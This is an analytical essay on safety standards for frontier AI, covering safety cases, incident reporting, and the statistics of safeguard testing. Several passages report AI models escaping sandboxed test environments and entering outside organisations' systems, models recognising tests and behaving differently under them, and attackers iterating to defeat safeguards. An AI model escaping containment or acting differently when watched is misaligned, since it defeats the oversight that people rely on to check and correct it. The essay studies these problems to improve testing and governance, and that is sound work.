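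Safety case templates help developers build an argument around their test results. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that Bisconti and Galisai want in the file for a high-risk AI system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways an attacker might use the model. For each one, it chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps and shows that the model fails them even with good tools and instructions. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument, for example by finding a type of attack that the list omits.

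Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure. The company argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its supporting claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its safeguards would probably stop some of the remaining dangers. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models detecting tests and behaving differently during them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has also introduced safety cases. A common template makes such arguments easier to write and review, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be.

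The supply of tools used to be more uneven. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI and examined 390 tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but fewer for discovering harms, communicating the results or holding anyone to account. The study covered AI in general, so its figures don't describe frontier models specifically. For those models, public risk reports and outside reviews have since improved communication. Brundage and colleagues still consider some tools immature, including ones that would let an auditor confirm that a company had disclosed all its major training runs. More test software wouldn't fill that gap, because auditors can't test a model they don't know exists.

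### How incidents change the rules

Developers and governments have several ways to collect feedback. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also publishes guidance, which Brundage and colleagues count among the recent improvements in outside assessment. Because members share this information in confidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular report led to a change in the guidance.

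SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and another state agency recommends updates to the law's main definitions. This could become structured feedback, since incidents would reach a body that can propose changes to shared definitions. The Carnegie report warns that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to work out how to prioritise the reports.

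Some draft guidance has changed in response to comments. NIST published its first draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a revision in January 2025 that added detail on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Comments on a draft can reveal unclear wording, but they don't replace reports from people who have tried to follow the finished text.

The Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of whether a failure leads to a better rule. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, investigated it and published their findings. OpenAI then changed its practices substantially. It no longer considers sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off computer environment) sufficient on its own. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal models that use tools, and has its strongest models try to escape from the sandbox.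 It also requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or use.

OpenAI also began rewriting its framework, and its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was responding partly to the breach and partly to its Astra model, which had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In October it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

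Developers as a group have responded most clearly by promising embedded evaluators and outside auditors, but they haven't yet turned that commitment into a shared requirement that anyone could test. Anthropic has acknowledged that the rules on evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. The new containment rules are OpenAI's own, but Anthropic has had the same problem. It has disclosed that Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and then entered the systems of outside organisations.

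## Would frontier AI safety standards need the same supports?

Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, offered to pay researchers to study how standards work in other industries, including why some become widely adopted. He hoped the answers would help people write standards for AI safety. He distinguished standards that protect other people from those that companies have an obvious reason to follow because they profit from making their products compatible with others or assuring customers of their quality. Karnofsky doubted that the profit motive would be enough for standards against global catastrophes from AI. He was mainly looking for standards that companies had adopted, sometimes under pressure, to show social responsibility, such as those for farm animal welfare.

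Several dozen case studies resulted. In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) listed those he had permission to share, which covered subjects including aviation, nuclear power and fair trade. He had not yet written up his own conclusions.

His distinction implies that TCP/IP, browser standards and FHIR are weak guides to AI safety, because their users gain directly from exchanging data. LEED, WCAG and FIPS 140 are closer comparisons. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, makes a similar distinction and draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees said that uptake of most international AI standards was low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions, and that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards committees. Language models work without a shared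 standard, so these companies have little technical reason to attend.

Large buyers sometimes force a standard on their suppliers, as the US government does with FIPS 140. Roberts and Ziosi think this is less likely for AI models, because they have customers in every sector and no single buyer has that much influence. Karnofsky suggested other rewards, such as good publicity, a stronger defence in lawsuits and the approval of employees and investors. These all raise *s* in the adoption condition.

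Karnofsky also suggested that a company might sign up in the hope that its competitors would follow, since caution is less of a disadvantage when everyone is cautious. That would make *e* larger than it is for most safety standards, but only if the competitors are willing to follow. He was working for Anthropic when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy appeared, and had led the drafting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

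### From a requirement to 30,000 trials

Current safety frameworks lack a requirement that outsiders can check and that the developer did not write, and conformance testing could supply one. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors design tests inconsistently because no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities. This makes the results hard to compare.

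Suppose a standard requires a safeguard to block requests for help in making biological weapons. A tester can't check this yet, because "help" could mean anything from a textbook fact to working instructions. The OASIS procedure for turning requirements into test assertions might produce these:

- If a request belongs to the prohibited class, the reply contains nothing on a confidential list of dangerous details.
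- If a request only resembles a prohibited one, such as a student's question about how vaccines work, the model answers it.

Without the second assertion, a model that refused every question about biology would pass. Both assertions apply to the product as customers use it, with its normal settings and filters.

For the first assertion, the testers draw requests at random from a large pool that experts have sorted. They start a new conversation for each request, record the reply and compare it with the list. If the service goes down during a trial, the result is inconclusive and they repeat the trial.

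Unlike a hash function, a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a safeguard may block a request once and let the same request through the next time. The standard therefore needs to set a maximum failure rate, for example 1 in 10,000, and testers need to know how many trials would show that a safeguard meets it.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

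(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 requests. If the safeguard fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
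|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the effect before relying on that count. The same question applies to AI tests. At two minutes per reply, a person would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 replies, so testers usually have software mark them. If the software misses a fifth of the harmful replies, 30,000 clean trials count as only 24,000, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 8,000.

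The Frontier Model Forum reports that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find mistakes in how the developer ran them and scoring methods with hidden biases. They also find models whose results change with small differences in wording. These problems are good reasons to have a written procedure and more than one tester.

### Why a safeguard can pass and still fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real requests resemble those in the pool. Suppose the testers write 300 requests and have software reword each one 100 times. If the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials contain little more information than 300 would, and the upper bound is closer to 1%.

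People who want dangerous answers try a request, work out why it failed and change it, rather than choosing requests at random. A trick that works half the time might not appear in the pool. The safeguard would then pass without a failure, but fail half the time for anyone who knew the trick, which could be thousands of people once somebody posted it online. Even an unskilled attacker can gain by persisting. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

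A standard could instead require a safeguard to withstand a fixed amount of skilled effort. For example, ten expert teams might each get 200 hours, a description of all known attacks and a large prize for success. The calculation then counts teams instead of requests. If all ten fail, solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. The bound would fall below 10% only if at least 29 teams tried and all failed.

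Finding that many teams would be difficult because few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also warns that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are trying. Still, such a test gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes, and a safeguard that several expert teams fail to break should stop most amateurs.

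Results also mislead when a model behaves differently under test. Volkswagen engineers installed software in some diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce exhaust fumes during them. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Evaluators have found statements in models' written reasoning that a task is probably a test, and Anthropic lists this as one way its August 2026 risk report could be wrong.

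A model's ability to recognise a test matters less when testing filters, because a filter is usually separate software that checks every conversation in the same way. It matters much more when testing whether a model would misuse its own abilities. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in 30,000 trials is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can make their tasks more realistic. They can also examine samples of real use after release, which can reveal behaviour the tests missed, much as energy bills reveal errors in the computer model of a LEED building.

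### Tests that go out of date

Test suites for frontier AI also need replacing more often than those for other products. Within about a year, models have gone from failing almost every question on some very difficult tests to answering nearly all of them correctly. If every new model gets full marks on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can no longer show which is more dangerous. Reviewers have also found errors in the questions or marking of several widely used tests.

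Publishing the tests makes this worse. A browser maker that builds its product to pass the shared web tests gives its users a working feature, but training a model on a published list of harmful requests may only teach it to refuse those requests. Some of the list therefore has to stay secret, even from a developer that fails and suspects the test was wrong. Gray and colleagues' idea of a board that settles disputes would help here, because its members could inspect the disputed requests in confidence.

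Another problem, noted by the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, is that language models change constantly, so a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued. The experts thought it might be better to certify the organisation, but, as with ISO 9001, good procedures don't guarantee a good product. If retesting each version in a laboratory took as long as it does for encryption products, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the test was finished.

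A more practical rule might be to rerun the automated tests after every update and bring in expert attackers only after large changes. The standard would have to define "large", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one way to do so. Its sample assessment allows in advance for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training, measured as a share of the computing used for the original training. The developer has to prepare a new assessment once improvements exceed this margin.

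### When the evidence shows neither safety nor danger

Pass-or-fail testing also works only if the evidence eventually becomes conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. An encryption laboratory can repeat or repair an inconclusive test, but a better test for dangerous AI capabilities may take years to develop. The standard therefore has to specify what the developer must do in the meantime.

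A developer that has to show the risk is low may have to add expensive safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist, but if someone else has to show the risk is high, the model may be in use for a long time before anyone can show this.

Attaching severe consequences to an assessment's result can also distort the assessment. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked certain capabilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy.

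Anthropic responded by removing the commitment to pause, which makes an honest finding less harmful to the developer but also less likely to lead to action. Outside testing would address the incentive more directly, as long as the testers don't depend on the developer for future work.

Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because this approach doesn't tie developers to one fixed test. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe unless the developer's argument for its safety convinces them. Industries such as energy and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics said design rules had not encouraged companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

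Testing alone can't be enough for one sample objective in their paper, which requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would instead have to argue that the model lacks an ability needed to cause such an event, or that several safeguards would all have to fail at once for one to happen.

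Critics say safety cases create false confidence because they are so hard to write or review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A conformance test is preferable for a single safeguard, because reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a reply contains a forbidden detail than on whether a long argument is convincing.

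### Who needs design tools?

The largest developers employ testing and security specialists who can work out how to meet a standard themselves. A template won't reduce their main burdens, such as computing for monitoring, delayed releases and complaints from customers whose legitimate requests safety filters block. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a tool that saved each a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly affect uptake.

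But large developers also struggle with coordination. According to Karnofsky, many departments had to help protect Anthropic's models against attempts to bypass one set of safeguards. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners that sell the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

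To write a public report on these safeguards, staff had to collect information from across the company, which helped them see the weakest points. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. A shared reporting template might have a similar effect at other companies at very little cost.

Tools matter more for smaller developers, auditors and companies that build products on someone else's model. In an essay on safety standards for advanced AI, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung recommend how-to guides to keep the cost of following a standard low. They also expect consistent standards to produce specialists whose skills transfer between employers. For auditors, the Frontier Model Forum lists secure test environments and computing power among the areas that need more work.

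A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model gives the model new instructions, connects it to customer data and may let it make payments. The developer's test results may not hold for that configuration, and the bank is unlikely to hire 29 expert teams to retest it. A ready-made set of tests would help the bank, just as a validated encryption library helps a small vendor.

Someone also has to turn general standards into usable tests. Roberts and Ziosi point out that a standard for shipping containers can include all the measurements a maker needs, whereas AI changes too quickly for a formal standard to include detailed test methods. They suggest pairing formal standards with more specific documents from other organisations. For example, a standard could require a safety evaluation, and developers could carry it out using benchmarks published by MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

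Shared tools can spread errors as well as good practice. If every developer uses the same software to mark replies, they will all miss the same kinds of harmful answer. The IETF's rule that two implementations must not share code was meant to prevent a similar problem, and an AI standard could likewise require developers to mark replies with two programs built by different teams.

### Feedback on rare or confidential events

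A standard for frontier AI would have to change often, but the first version may matter most. Karnofsky drew this lesson from a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare standards. People who revise a standard probably try to keep the companies that already follow it, so the first draft can determine how strict it will be for years. Bollard suggested meeting companies and other affected groups before the drafting gets far.

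Companies can take part in standards work much more easily than other groups. One expert Roberts and Ziosi interviewed contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Wider participation also has drawbacks, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions a committee had nearly settled. Short public trials of a draft test, with written answers to every comment, would let people contribute without attending meetings for years.

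Feedback on the worst harms is harder to get, since nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to learn how often they happen. Suppose five developers each operate for four years without a catastrophe. Those 20 developer-years are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% a year for each developer. The true risk could be close to zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can similarly make an unobserved drug side effect seem more common than it is.

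A standards body would therefore have to learn mainly from smaller failures, such as a filter that stops working after an update, a model that gets out of a sealed test environment, or a new trick that defeats several companies' safeguards. These happen often enough to study. The Hugging Face attack was far from a catastrophe, but it led OpenAI to change how it confines and monitors its models.

Many of these reports can't be public, because a full description of a successful attack would help other attackers. Developers could give the details to a small body required to keep them secret. That body would publish how many reports it had received and which requirements it had changed because of them, so outsiders could see whether the reports affected the standard.

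HL7 requires comments from implementers before parts of FHIR can advance. A similar rule for AI could keep a safety test in draft until several developers and outside assessors had tried it and reported any problems.

Developers would also need a reason to report incidents. If every report brought a fine or bad publicity, they might look less carefully for failures. A law can punish companies that hide incidents and be lenient with those that report promptly, though it would still need penalties for serious negligence.

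### Build standards now or wait?

Those who want to build auditing now argue that new institutions take years to become useful. While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues urged safety researchers to join standards bodies and consider whether they needed a new one. Otherwise, researchers might find a good safety method but have no quick way to make it a requirement. The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues similarly starts with simple audits.

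An early AI audit could sound authoritative while checking little. Karnofsky gave bond ratings as an example of this kind of failure. Outside rating agencies misjudged how likely borrowers were to repay, and some institutions that were supposed to be cautious took on too much risk. An early AI audit should therefore state which claims it tested and which it did not.

The Frontier Model Forum gives more weight to evaluation science and wants testing methods, best practice and tools to advance alongside "longer-term standards". This is reasonable when tests can become outdated within a year and a requirement is hard to change once laws refer to it, as with WCAG's contrast formula. But the Forum's members are the companies that the standards would restrict, so they have an interest in delaying them. Waiting also hinders the science. IEEE corrected its standard for electricity grid monitors partly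 because NIST's tests of real products exposed mistakes in an earlier version. A voluntary draft standard for AI could expose mistakes in the same way before any law depended on it.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should not try to settle the newest questions. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and its committees work by consensus, which is hard to reach on questions of value. Their case study is bias in language models. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. One interviewee said that a system following a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

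One proposal is for ISO and similar bodies to standardise established practices, such as risk management, and leave new tests to AI safety institutes and industry consortia. People disagree about how much extreme risk is acceptable and who should bear it, although such risks may seem less contested than fairness because almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. Industry consortia also have the same conflict of interest as the Frontier Model Forum, which makes government institutes better placed to write the tests that decide whether a model passes.

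Some readers of *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, an essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, doubted that standards could do much for the most advanced AI. One, who had written an earlier report on the subject, said standards spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else but have difficulty influencing the leaders. Another suspected that a safe developer would have to go beyond any standard, so compliance would only distract it. That may be true of the most careful developer, but it is a weak objection to a minimum requirement for less careful ones.

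A committee that can't agree on a test can also decide not to adopt one. One reader of Karnofsky's 2023 call objected that nobody really knows how to verify the safety of a sufficiently powerful system. Koen Holtman, an AI alignment researcher who sat on the EU committee JTC 21, replied that "deciding not to agree is always an option". If the experts don't accept any evidence-based way to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard gives its developer no way to comply, and where the law requires compliance, the developer can't sell the system. Holtman added that the AI Act would allow other ways to comply, but none would let a developer escape expert scrutiny.

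His answer deals with the logical problem, because a standard can be useful without a test for every system. How well it works in practice depends on the law behind the standard. If the standard is voluntary, a developer with no way to comply can ignore it. Lawmakers may also postpone a duty when there is no agreed way to meet it, as the EU did for high-risk systems in 2026. And a committee that works by consensus may approve a weak test rather than none if some members' employers would lose sales without one.

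Another approach is to rely mainly on law and liability. A court can deal with a harm that no test anticipated, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even without a standard. This works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but a company with $500 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $500 million. Courts would also need some measure of reasonable care. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US regulators had already suggested that following independent standards could help a company show that it complied with the law.

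Legislators can impose safety requirements without waiting for harm, but Karnofsky finds they are much more willing to require what developers already do. Laws requiring companies to have a safety framework have passed, but no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. He therefore wants companies to set themselves "ambitious but achievable" goals and hopes regulation will later make more of their practices compulsory.

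This approach suits his employer, which would have a large say in what counts as achievable. FHIR's history gives it some support, because developers had used the standard for years before the US rule. For AI, a few developers could first let outsiders run the same safeguard test on all their models and publish the results. A law could then require that test of every frontier developer, including those that had refused to take part.
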